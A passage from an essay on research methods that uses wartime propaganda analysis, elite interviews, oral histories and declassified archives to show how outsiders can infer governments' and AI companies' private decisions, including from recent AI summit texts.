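The American analysts at the FCC did worse than the British on the V-weapons, according to the CIA reviewer, and they also missed signs of German concern about North Africa, where Allied forces landed in November 1942. They were working on their own and, unlike the British, had not been briefed to look for those signs, so they kept looking for clues to Germany's attitude to a second front across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

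The evidence the analysts needed was apparently in the same broadcasts. Lee describes the same problem in archives, where a scholar who looks up "religion" finds religion. But the analysts had accepted the common assumption about where a landing would come, rather than choosing a search term to suit a theory.

Briefing the analysts would have helped, but it could also have biased them. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a history of American propaganda analysis, describes a later RAND study that recommended keeping propaganda analysts separate from political analysts, so that their findings would count as independent evidence. If the analysts know what a spy has reported, they may read it into the broadcasts, and then neither source can be used to check the other. One compromise would be to give them a list of all the plausible landing places without saying which one the planners favoured.

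Official statements may sometimes contain no sign of a planned action because the government has chosen not to prepare its public for it. George's notes list actions that would shock people at home, such as a declaration of war, the use of a weapon they consider immoral, or the arrest of the country's own leaders. A government has a strong reason to prepare its public for these. It has less reason to announce a victory or larger food rations in advance, and a leadership that doubts its offensive will succeed has good reason to say nothing about it. The review adds that inferring the purpose of a major action after it has happened may be more useful to policymakers than predicting the action.

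### Why it worked on Goebbels

German broadcasting suited this method because the government controlled it. Goebbels could tell every station what to say about captured airmen and expect editors to obey, so an analyst could treat a change in wording as a government decision. In a country with a free press, the same change might only mean that a different journalist had written the report.

The analysts also had a fair idea of the strategy. The V-weapon estimate depended on the claim that Goebbels feared disappointing the German public. If he had been willing to promise anything to get through the winter, the three-month limit would have been worthless. Doob's study of the diary, which sets out the principles Goebbels followed, appeared after the war, so the analysts had to infer those principles from the same broadcasts they were using them to interpret. This leaves some danger of circular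 reasoning.

Finally, German radio broadcast every day, so the analysts could tell an unusual week from a normal one. American army analysts in the Korean War tried to chart the themes of enemy leaflets, but Terrazas records that the leaflets came in too irregularly for accurate counts, and the analysts gradually gave up the charts.

### Counting words or reading closely

In the 1940s most people doing systematic research on propaganda counted things, such as how often a newspaper mentioned peace. Harold Lasswell, Daniel Lerner and Ithiel de Sola Pool, who helped found the field, wrote in 1952 that there was "no reason for content analysis unless the question one wants answered is quantitative" (quoted in *Content Analysis Introduction*).

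Counting words or phrases would miss much of what helped the FCC analysts. A phrase that appears once, in the right place, can matter more than one that appears a hundred times, and so can the absence of a phrase that listeners would expect. George called features that are either present or absent "dichotomous attributes". The CIA reviewer thought George overstated parts of his case about quantitative techniques, and pointed out that George had also criticised the FCC for not using more systematic procedures on some questions. The reviewer thought the real issue was how to combine quantitative and qualitative analysis for each intelligence problem.

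Counting words has an advantage over close reading because two people who count the same words should get the same number. A close reader can always find a subtle shift, particularly if they already know the outcome. But a count needs plenty of text from a stable author, and it can't show why a phrase disappeared.

In *Content Analysis for Intelligence Purposes*, a review of George's book, de Sola Pool (1960) cites two studies that read Soviet texts in a similar way. Nathan Leites and two colleagues compared the tributes that members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, wrote for Stalin's seventieth birthday, and used differences in the praise to infer who stood closest to him. Myron Rush traced Khrushchev's rise partly through the capital letters that the Soviet press began to give his title. The Soviet press was also controlled, and its editors did not change a leader's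 title by accident.

Propaganda analysis had at least one other striking success. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops entered North Korea, analysts at the CIA, which had taken over the FCC's monitoring service, judged from China's unusual propaganda campaign that the force numbered at least 100,000. Terrazas writes that other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". The CIA also concluded that analysing earlier propaganda would have given warning of Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc in 1948. This is much weaker evidence, because the people looking for the warning already knew about the break.

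A rival office in the CIA thought analysts should draw conclusions only about the propaganda itself, and called going further "dangerous" and "hazardous". The monitoring service began printing a warning on its reports that readers should check inferences from propaganda alone against other evidence before accepting them.

### Reading the AI summits

Since 2023 governments have held four large summits on AI, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and published a joint text at each one. These texts are the nearest thing in AI policy to a regular series of official statements, so researchers may want to read them the way the FCC analysts read German radio.

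| Text | Signatories | United States | Britain | China | Language on the gravest risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | "severe risks" |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Refused | Signed | None comparable |
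| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed | Signed | None comparable |

The summit statements are poor evidence that governments stopped worrying about catastrophe between May 2024 and February 2025, though that may be partly true. Each summit had a different host with a large say in the agenda and the drafting, so the wording could have changed because opinions changed or just because the host did. France called its meeting an "action summit" and wanted to attract investment. India called its meeting an "impact summit" and emphasised development and wider access to AI.

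The list of signatories also grew. Suppose any government can have a phrase removed and each has a 3% chance of wanting to. The phrase will survive 43% of the time with 28 governments and 16% of the time with 60. If it is missing from a text with 60 signatories, the probability that any particular government objected rises only from 3% to about 3.6%. In real negotiations, an American or Chinese objection counts for more than most. Still, a reader of the Paris text doesn't know who dropped a phrase, as the analysts did when Goebbels dropped one.

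A refusal to sign is more informative because a single government makes the decision and bears any embarrassment. In his Paris speech, Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation of AI, so the American refusal surprised few people. The British refusal is more interesting because Britain had started the series of summits. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Many observers thought Britain was following the United States, which the prime minister's office denied.

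Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. This fits the official explanation, but it would also have pleased Washington, so it does little to show which explanation is right. Later that month the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a planned AI bill to align with the Trump administration. That supports the view that Britain was following the United States, although it concerns a different decision. Britain then signed the New Delhi text, which was general, voluntary and no stricter on security than the Paris one. If weak wording on security had been the main obstacle in Paris, it should have been an obstacle in New Delhi too, and the obvious difference was that the United States also signed the New Delhi text.

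Comparing the two decisions gives better evidence than either government's statement, and an outsider can do it without knowing what anyone said in private. It doesn't prove that Britain was following Washington, because ministers may have cared less about the wording a year later, or decided that a second refusal would offend India for no benefit.

The United States signed the text in New Delhi, but Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the same summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. The signature therefore probably shows how little the text required of anyone, and is weak evidence that American policy had softened since Paris.

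China's choices are harder to interpret. It sent officials to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement, then signed in Paris and New Delhi. Beijing might have disliked Seoul's detailed language on dangerous capabilities, or joining a text that the United States and its allies had largely shaped. The later signatures fit both explanations, because the Paris and New Delhi texts had less of that language and many more signatories from outside the American alliance.

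The reasoning about Goebbels's promises applies roughly to the 16 AI companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. A company that accepts a public deadline presumably expects to meet it. But several missed it and faced almost no consequences, so a dated promise from an AI company is weaker evidence of its private plans than Goebbels's promises of retaliation were of Germany's plans.

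Even one government's statements may not have a single author, as the rewriting of the American executive order suggests. A change between two White House statements may mean the policy changed or a different office wrote the second one. The method should work better on documents that one body controls and reissues, such as the Chinese foreign ministry's accounts of its meetings on AI. A researcher could compare how the ministry describes the same meeting in Chinese and in English, as the FCC analysts could compare Germany's domestic and foreign broadcasts.

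## What can interviews with insiders establish?

A researcher who cannot tell from public statements why Britain refused to sign the Paris text can ask the officials who worked on the refusal. Political scientists call this an elite interview, a research interview with someone chosen for what they know from taking part in a decision or watching it closely. Despite the name, that person can be fairly junior. A note-taker who sat through every meeting may know more about the order of events than the minister who attended only the last one. Interviews can also recover things nobody wrote down, such as what happened in the Danish ministry's unminuted meetings with technology companies, if someone still remembers.

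### Whom to ask

Tansey (2007) argues in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* that researchers doing process tracing should seek out the people most involved in the events they study, rather than sample at random. Random sampling lets pollsters generalise to a population, but process tracing aims to explain particular events. Suppose 300 officials, lobbyists and advisers work on an AI rule, but only four of them settle a disputed clause. A random sample of 30 would miss all four about 65% of the time, leaving the researcher with 30 second-hand accounts.

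A large number of interviews does not guarantee quality. In 2021 the sociology journal *Gender & Society* warned contributors that it would look carefully at papers based only on interviews if they used fewer than 35. In *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024) compare two articles from one political science journal, one with more than 600 interviews and the other with 35, and argue that the first does not automatically have stronger evidence. The smaller study asked why decision-makers in two Latin American regional organisations had adopted enforceable democracy clauses, which few people were in a position to know.

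Researchers usually begin by identifying who took part in the negotiations, using attendance lists, organisation charts and the transcripts of public inquiries. They should note the post each person held at the time, which may differ from their current one. They then ask each interviewee to suggest others. This method, called snowball sampling, finds assistants and advisers who appear on no list, but people tend to recommend their friends and allies. If every referral leads to the trade ministry, and the records show that security officials attended the same meetings, the researcher knows that the security officials' accounts are missing.

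Getting an interview is often harder than choosing whom to interview. Cairney, Williams and Head (2026) argue in *Interviewing policymaker elites* that video calls and automatic transcription have made interviews with policymakers easier to arrange, but that officials have less reason than before to risk talking to strangers. Researchers often get access through existing contacts. Doctoral students tend to admit this only when examiners ask, and some mention family connections. Depending on contacts is a problem for anyone relying on the results, because a researcher with different contacts might have heard a different account.

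### Terms and questions

Before the interview starts, both people need to agree what the researcher may do with the answers. "On the record" normally means the researcher may quote and name the speaker. "On background" normally means the researcher may use the information but can describe the speaker only in general terms, such as "a former official". Some people will talk only if nothing they say appears in print. Such interviews can still help, for instance if an official explains which month's emails to request. People use these labels differently, so it is safer to spell out the terms.

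Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend asking questions in the order of the causal chain that the researcher is testing, and interviewing people in roughly that order too. An interviewer studying the American executive order on AI would ask what the draft said in mid-May, who sent comments on it, and when anyone first suggested 30 days. The interviewer would then ask why the president had changed his mind. An interviewee who explains the motive first is likely to make later answers fit it, and dates and drafts are easier to check than motives. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo also recommend asking explicitly about rival explanations, because an interviewer who asks only about lobbying may take the lack of testimony about other causes as evidence against them.

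Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt (2025), in *Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods*, take a similar approach to evaluating public programmes. They use a detailed theory of each step in the process to decide whom to interview and what to ask.

Showing people old documents can revive their memories, but an official who has just read a memo may repeat its contents and believe they are remembering them. One precaution is to ask for an unaided account first, then show them the memo, and note which statements came before it.

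### John Dean and the tapes

The best-known comparison of an insider's memory with a recording comes from the Watergate scandal. In June 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, testified to a Senate committee about conversations with Nixon in so much detail that some writers called him a human tape recorder. The public then learned that Nixon had taped the conversations. In *John Dean's memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony about two of these conversations with the transcripts.

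Dean recalled that on 15 September 1972 Nixon had asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and said he appreciated how difficult the task had been. The recording of that part of the meeting contains none of this. Dean also remembered Nixon saying that a million dollars in hush money would be no problem, but he dated the conversation to 13 March 1973 instead of 21 March.

Dean was right about the most important facts. Nixon knew about the cover-up, and his most senior staff went to prison for what Dean had said they did. Neisser argues that Dean was in a sense telling the truth even where his testimony was wrong.

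Dean is only one witness, and an unusual one. He was under oath, knew that powerful people would dispute every word, and had used newspaper clippings to help reconstruct the order of events. Most officials prepare much less for an academic interview. The first conversation had also taken place only nine months before he testified, while researchers often ask about events from years earlier.

Given this pattern, an insider's claim that a company and a ministry were working together on a rule deserves more trust than the insider's account of who said what, or on which day. But process tracing often depends on exact dates. An official might sincerely remember that a 30-day draft of the executive order existed before David Sacks's visit to Trump, which would point to disagreement among agencies, rather than lobbying, as the explanation. If that memory were off by eight days, as Dean's was, the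 draft could have come after the visit. A dated email would be better evidence of the timing than several such recollections.

### Credit, shared stories and refusals

Dean remembered praise that Nixon had not given at that point, which is a mild example of self-credit. People who took part in important events tend to exaggerate their own role, often without meaning to. Interviewers can check for this by asking each participant what the others contributed and comparing the answers. If three advisers each say they persuaded the minister, at least two are probably exaggerating. Testimony that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. A lobbyist who says the ministry had already decided before the company called is giving up credit, so the claim is less likely to be a boast, although a lobbyist might also say this to avoid a scandal.

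Shared stories are harder to spot because they look like confirmation. Colleagues talk about what happened, read the same press coverage and gradually settle on one version. Suppose five officials give the same account, and each is three times as likely to give it if it is true than if it is false. If they all speak from their own knowledge, the combined likelihood ratio is 3⁵, or 243. If four of them are repeating what they heard from the fifth, it is still 3. The researcher should therefore ask each of them how they know. Identical phrases suggest a common source, and identical mistakes suggest it more strongly, since people rarely make the same mistake independently.

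A refusal does more damage when it comes from the people who know most, because cross-checking the other interviews cannot make up for it. Suppose that twelve officials attended the meetings about a rule, and a researcher suspects that a company privately asked three of them for an exemption. Eight of the twelve give interviews, and nobody mentions a request. If the three were as willing to talk as everyone else, each had a two-thirds chance of being interviewed. Assume that an interviewee who knew about the request would mention it half the time. The chance that the interviews would reveal a real request is then about 70%, so hearing nothing should lower the researcher's estimate that the company made one from 50% to 23%. If knowing about the request made the three reluctant, with only a 30% chance each of giving an interview, the chance of revealing it is 39%, and the estimate should fall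 only to 38%.

A researcher can't correct for refusals without a record of who refused. Noting that four people declined is of some use, but noting that three of them handled the ministry's contacts with companies is much more useful. Refusing is weak evidence of having something to hide, because civil servants in many countries must keep their advice to ministers confidential, and most would refuse whatever had happened. For comparison, the researcher could check how often officials from the same office agree to talk about a dull subject.

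### The Middle East arms control interviews

One oral history project faced all of these problems at once. After the 1991 Madrid peace conference, thirteen Arab states, Israel, a Palestinian delegation and several outside powers took part in a working group on Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS), which met until 1995. The participants had agreed to keep no official records, so when Middle Eastern diplomats began new consultations on arms control in 2013, they had no comprehensive first-hand account to draw on.

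In 2014 Murauskaite, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, described a design that began with individual interviews, moved on to group interviews with each national delegation, and ended with a joint session of representatives from every delegation. The order matters because once an Israeli negotiator has heard an Egyptian one describe a meeting, nobody can recover what the Israeli would have said unprompted. Junior members of a delegation may also hesitate to contradict their former head. Individual interviews record each person's version before these pressures begin, and the group sessions then let people correct one another.

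*An Oral History of the Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group* (Notte and Kane, 2022) reports on the finished project. Notte, Kane and their colleagues interviewed 40 delegates by video in 2020 and 2021, asking different people the same central questions so that they could compare the answers. About twenty of the 40 joined an online roundtable in November 2021. The project also collected hundreds of documents, and a digital archive at the University of Maryland covers these and the interviews.

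Notte and Kane acknowledge gaps in their interviews. Some important diplomats had died, a few declined, and others could not be found, especially from Russia, the Gulf and North Africa. The missing Russian accounts are a serious loss because Russia chaired the group jointly with the United States. After three decades, some interviewees remembered far more than others, and Notte and Kane suspected that some had overstated their own importance. They tried to correct for this by checking accounts against one another.

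The passage of time also has advantages. Notte and Kane point out that people may speak more honestly once they no longer have a career to protect, and 33 of the 40 interviewees agreed to let the project publish their transcripts. The other seven spoke on condition that their transcripts not be published, though their interviews still informed the analysis. The written study doesn't attribute quotations to named individuals, but anyone can look for them in the published transcripts, which most interview research doesn't allow.

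Researchers can also check interviewees' claims against the dates of events. One Egyptian interviewee said that the prospect of somebody using weapons of mass destruction in a regional war "was really the impetus for Egypt's proactive position" on controlling them. Notte and Kane include the remark in a passage about the 1991 Gulf War and Iraq's weapons programmes. But President Hosni Mubarak had proposed a zone free of such weapons in April 1990, four months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, so the Gulf War can't have started Egypt's policy. The interviewee could still be right, since Iraq had used gas against Iran and the Kurds in the 1980s, and Saddam Hussein had threatened Israel with chemical weapons early that April.

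All the interviewees agreed that changes in the region and the wider world had created a good opportunity for the talks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some participants had published their own analyses long before the interviews, and the end of the Cold War is an obvious explanation in hindsight. The differences between the delegations are probably better evidence, because nobody had an obvious reason to coordinate their accounts of them. Egyptian, Israeli and American negotiators still described positions so far apart that Notte and Kane think there was little room for progress.

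The documents are less balanced than the interviews. Most came from diplomats on the American delegation or from American presidential libraries. When an American and an Egyptian remember a meeting differently, the researcher may find an American memo about it and no Egyptian one, so the American's memory will tend to seem more accurate.

### Who influences American AI policy?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues used interviews to study regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). Kevin Wei, the first author, held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with a serving and a former congressional staffer, five with people in academia and research, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with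 people at think tanks in the European Union and Britain. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The team kept all interviewees anonymous and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways companies can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which were most relevant to AI.

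| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and appointments | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding some facts about AI systems and publicising others | 9 |
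| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy by way of the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slowing down the bodies that write rules or standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

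These counts show what informed people believed in early 2024, not how often companies captured a policy. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at all. Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, which could mean that it changes many decisions, or that many people have seen it happen without knowing whether it works.

The study's ranking of channels may partly reflect how visible each one is. Companies set agendas in public, through conferences, open letters and published safety policies, so almost any expert will have noticed. When a company slows down a technical committee, mainly the other members see it. The only interviewee to mention such delays worked at a think tank in the European Union, where standards bodies were writing the technical rules to accompany the AI Act. The study also leaves private threats out of its discussion as less relevant to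 the United States. That may be right, but a think-tank researcher is also less likely to hear about threats than about any other channel.

Some accounts in the study probably match only because the interviewees had heard the same story. Two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act. The press had covered the case widely, so the second mention adds very little evidence.

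The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest is. They named 14 different goals for regulation, and two people who want different things from a law will disagree about whether industry has captured it. To measure how often capture happens, a researcher would need to start from decisions. For example, they could take 50 disputed provisions, find out what companies asked for in each, and work out which would have been different without the companies' influence. Interviews would be one source of evidence for each provision.

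The study is more useful for suggesting what to investigate. Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the form of capture that public debate tends to emphasise. One congressional interviewee said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. A researcher could test that against companies' comments on draft rules. Like the ACRS interviewees' remarks, these claims are stronger evidence when the speaker was present, and the two interviewees from Congress were better placed than most to describe lobbying there.

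### What researchers disclose about their interviews

Readers can weigh interviews only if the researcher explains how they took place. In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* (2025), Tuncel examined how well scholars do this in 13 leading journals from 2000 to 2023. Of the 14,750 articles published, 145 (about 1%) used elite interviews, with between two and 513 interviews per article.

| Information | Share of articles without it | Could publishing it expose a source? |
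|---|---|---|
| Number of interviews | 26% | Hardly ever |
| How the researcher recruited people | 71% | Rarely |
| Format, such as fixed or open questions | About 60% | No |
| The questions | 90% | Rarely |
| List of interviewees, with roles or occupations | 82% | Yes, if few people held the role |
| Reasons for naming people or keeping them anonymous | About 88% | Rarely |

The first two columns come from Tuncel's figures, and the third is a judgement. All interviewees were anonymous in 70% of the articles, all were named in 23%, and the rest had some of each. Only a few articles gave response rates or explained why people refused, although Tuncel stresses that the people a researcher could not reach may matter as much as those who talked.

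Practice seems to be improving, since nearly all the articles that include their interview questions date from 2018 or later. Articles with an online appendix were also significantly more likely to describe consent, anonymity and ethical review. This doesn't show that compulsory appendices would improve disclosure, because authors who choose to write one probably already care more about it. Tuncel recommends appendices that cover a short list of minimum items, but doesn't want detailed ones to be mandatory and worries that heavy requirements would burden researchers with little time or money.

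Cairney and colleagues raise a different objection, that transparency can make sources unwilling to talk. Researchers are now trained to record interviews, transcribe them in full and analyse them systematically in a way others can inspect. But some officials will share anything interesting only if they are not recorded, so that they can later deny having said it. The researcher then has to take brief notes, write up the conversation immediately afterwards, and do without exact quotations. Cairney and colleagues also describe offering to let interviewees read the paper before publication, which reassures them but lets them press for changes.

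This evidence comes from the experience of three researchers and the literature they reviewed, and they do not measure how many sources disclosure rules deter. They report that officials usually allow recording if the researcher promises confidentiality and agrees to switch off the recorder for some answers. The conflict is therefore mostly about publishing names and transcripts. It does not explain why a quarter of the articles in Tuncel's sample omit the number of interviews, since reporting it would rarely deter anyone. Journals could require everything in the table except the list of interviewees without making sources much less candid. For the list, broad descriptions such as "a congressional staffer", which Wei and colleagues use, are a reasonable compromise, though they make it hard for a reader to tell whether the speaker was present at the negotiations.

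### Obstacles in AI policy

Interviewing is harder in AI policy than in most fields because many of the people who know most have signed agreements not to talk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. After the story appeared, it released former employees from the promise, but ordinary confidentiality clauses about trade secrets remained.

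Agreements that restrict what former employees can say make a sample of interviewees less representative as well as smaller. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign one and became one of the company's best-known critics. A researcher who interviewed only former employees who were free to speak would have met people with stronger objections to OpenAI than those who had signed. Asking interviewees at the start which subjects they cannot discuss helps to show whether they are silent because of a contract or because they don't know the answer. This would not have worked with a contract that forbade signatories to mention it.

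People also move between companies and government. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described AI companies hiring former congressional staff as lobbyists, and one recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's closed forums on AI. The hire may have helped, but the company might have had two seats anyway. Interviewees disagreed about how much these moves mattered in early 2024, and some expected them to become more common once there were rules to interpret.

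Someone who has worked for both the government and an AI company can be an excellent source but still have loyalties to both. A former official now at an AI company may describe the government's reasoning in terms that suit the new employer, and a current official who hopes to join a company may avoid embarrassing it. Interviewers should record the job the person held at the time of the events and the one they hold now. This would also settle questions that press reports leave open, such as whether Sacks still held a government post when he went to see Trump.

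Very few people know about any one decision. If only three or four officials matter on a question, as Charbel-Raphael suggests, a phrase such as "a White House official involved in the review" barely hides the source's identity. Interviewees know this and will be careful about what they say.

A small pool also weakens triangulation. Suppose 20 people have useful knowledge of the American framework for reviewing AI models, and two researchers each interview five of them, chosen at random. There is an 81% chance that at least one person appears in both studies. In practice the overlap would be larger, because both researchers would seek out the best-placed people, as would reporters. If the interviewees are all anonymous, a reader could mistake two studies and a news story for three independent sources when all three rely on the same official. Researchers could reduce the problem by privately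 asking interviewees who else had interviewed them, and publishing how many had already given their account to someone else.

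## What did arms-control archives show that contemporaries had missed?

Interviews cannot uncover a secret if everyone who knows it agrees to keep it. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and eight of his officials kept a secret that nobody on the American side fully admitted until 1989. Historians could then check the admission against files from Washington and Moscow. In several arms-control cases like this one, later evidence shows how close outsiders had come to the truth.

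### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The United States had its own nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey and Italy. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy's written reply did not mention Turkey, but offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles were removed. Khrushchev accepted the next day.

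American officials then denied any trade, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, both did so before Congress. When the United States removed the Jupiters in 1963, officials called this modernisation, because submarines with Polaris missiles would replace them. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, has posted State Department instructions telling embassies to avoid any "fallacious comparison" with Cuba. The department did not want officials to help journalists photograph the dismantling, but it also advised Italy and Turkey not to stop anyone from photographing the trucks, since that would create too much "mystery".

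Many people suspected a missile trade at the time. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and told the American embassy that "almost everyone" he met suspected an agreement with the Russians, and that some of them pointed to a 1 April deadline for starting to remove the missiles. Italy's prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and McNamara about a trade, and both denied it. In Washington, Senator John Stennis and some State Department officials believed there had been one. A colleague of those officials, who was sure that their superiors had rejected a trade, asked for an "accurate reading".

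The 1 April deadline was a better clue than the Italians could have known. On the evening of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that removing the missiles from Turkey would take four or five months, and 1 April was five months and five days later. American officials saw that the deadline could give this away and agreed to leave the date out of their messages to Italy and Turkey, but their hurry still showed. When Italy's defence minister said it would be better to remove the missiles after 1 April, so that they would not become an election issue, the American ambassador replied that Washington wanted it done as soon as possible.

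A government that was only replacing old equipment would probably have waited a few weeks to oblige an ally. But the Jupiters were easy targets, and the crisis could simply have persuaded Kennedy that they were dangerous to keep, which is roughly what McNamara told Fanfani. The suspicion of a secret deal was reasonable in 1963, but outsiders did not have the evidence to prove it.

Memoirs by two interested parties then gave conflicting accounts. Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, a year after his assassination, gave the public its first sign that he and Dobrynin had discussed Turkey. In the published text, he refuses any "quid pro quo" and says only that the missiles there would soon be gone anyway. Khrushchev, in a volume of his memoirs published in 1974, stated flatly that the president had promised to remove them in exchange. Bernstein (1980), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*,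 openly asked whether Kennedy had really rejected the Soviet proposal, and many scholars came to share that suspicion. Former officials still insisted that Robert Kennedy had offered no more than an informal assurance.

At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin complained that Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, did not make the deal clear. Theodore Sorensen, who had been President Kennedy's speechwriter, then made what he called a confession. He had edited the book from Robert Kennedy's diaries, which were "very explicit" that Turkey was part of the deal, and he had cut this because it was still a secret even on the American side.

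A few years later historians obtained the cable Dobrynin sent to Moscow after the meeting. The National Security Archive reprints it beside the other accounts.

| Subject | *Thirteen Days* (1969) | Khrushchev's memoirs (1970 and 1974) | Dobrynin's cable (27 October 1962) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Turkey | No bargain, but they would go soon | The president promised to remove them in exchange | The president was ready to agree, needed four or five months, and could say nothing publicly |
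| American generals | Not mentioned in the account of the meeting | Might overthrow the president | Some were "itching for a fight" |
| Reply by the next day | Needed, though "not an ultimatum" | Not mentioned | "A request, and not an ultimatum" |

Dobrynin's cable corrects both memoirs. It shows that Robert Kennedy offered an agreement on condition of secrecy, and that Khrushchev misremembered a remark about hot-headed generals as a warning of a coup. Dobrynin may have shaded his report too, for example by making his own replies sound firmer. But he had much less reason to improve the story than the memoir writers did, because he wrote it that night, before anyone knew how the crisis would end, and his superiors needed it to decide what to do. His account also agrees with what Sorensen, who had been on the opposite side, said about the diaries.

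Kennedy had also secretly recorded many of his advisers' meetings, and researchers gained access to the tapes in stages from the 1980s. On the tapes, Kennedy becomes more interested in a trade while several advisers object. McNamara and Vice-President Lyndon Johnson suggest that the Polaris submarines could justify removing the Jupiters, an argument that became the official explanation. But Kennedy did not record the short meeting at which the nine agreed on the private message. The tapes help to explain why he made the offer, but Dobrynin's cable is better evidence that his brother delivered it.

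Outsiders suspected within weeks that Kennedy had traded American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba, but no insider admitted it for 26 years, and English-speaking readers could not see the Soviet cable about it for about 32. By then Johnson, whom Kennedy had not told, had been president. The CWIHP Bulletin, a journal of Cold War documents, links the version of the crisis in Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* to the "calibrated" escalation of the Vietnam War. Policymakers who believed that Khrushchev had yielded to pressure alone would have overestimated what pressure could do.

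Burr and Nuti found that many of the American files on the withdrawal of Jupiter missiles from Italy and Turkey were still closed 60 years later. Around 2001, officials removed many documents from previously open State Department files. The Pentagon sometimes deletes the two countries' names from the records it releases, even though the Italian air force has published a history of its Jupiter unit with photographs and operating diagrams.

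### Old enemies at one table

The Moscow conference used critical oral history, a method that the American scholar James Blight and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. The organisers invite former decision-makers from each side, give them declassified documents to read beforehand, and seat them with historians who know the documents. Anyone can challenge a recollection by quoting a document or describing how the other side saw the event.

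In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Raymond Garthoff, a former American official, describes an earlier meeting at Harvard in October 1987, the first to bring three knowledgeable Soviet participants together with American scholars and veterans of the crisis. He thought it yielded some new information but mattered most as the start of a dialogue.

The method helped with the Jupiters because Dobrynin had been in the room with Robert Kennedy and could tell Sorensen that his account was wrong. An American interviewer could only have said that it looked doubtful. The correction also depended on political change, since Soviet diplomats were not free to publish their own accounts until the reforms of the late 1980s.

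A conference can also leave historians with two doubtful accounts instead of one. In 1964 a former State Department official revealed that John Scali, a television reporter, had carried messages during the Cuban missile crisis between the American government and Aleksandr Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington. Fursenko and Naftali explain in *The Scali-Feklisov Channel in the Cuban Missile Crisis* that scholars generally assumed the Kremlin had used Feklisov to test a possible settlement. Feklisov disputed this at the 1989 conference. His memory was no more reliable than Scali's, and he had his own reputation to protect, so historians needed Soviet records to go further. Dobrynin's cable was little help because, although it mentions the Scali contact, someone whited out the next line and a half before its release.

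At a conference in Havana in 1992, Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who had helped plan the 1962 Soviet deployment in Cuba, said that Soviet forces there had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons and that their commander had been allowed to use them against an American invasion. Documents later confirmed that the warheads were there, a fact Gribkov was unlikely to have misremembered. His claim about the commander's authority has weaker support, because the written order granting it turned out to be an unsigned draft.

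As in any group interview, participants may adjust their accounts to match one another's. Mistakes can also go uncorrected. Sorensen told the Moscow conference that six people had been at the meeting about the private message, but the published memoir of McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, lists nine.

### Two negotiations at once

American and Soviet delegations began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. They met alternately in Helsinki and Vienna, with Gerard Smith leading the Americans. The Soviets wanted an agreement only on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. President Nixon also wanted limits on offensive missiles, because the Soviet Union was building them quickly.

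On 20 May 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would work on ABM limits that year, together with some restraints on offensive weapons. The public assumed the delegations had negotiated this. Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, planned to tell the press that negotiations "at a number of levels" had led to the announcement and to leave out his own part.

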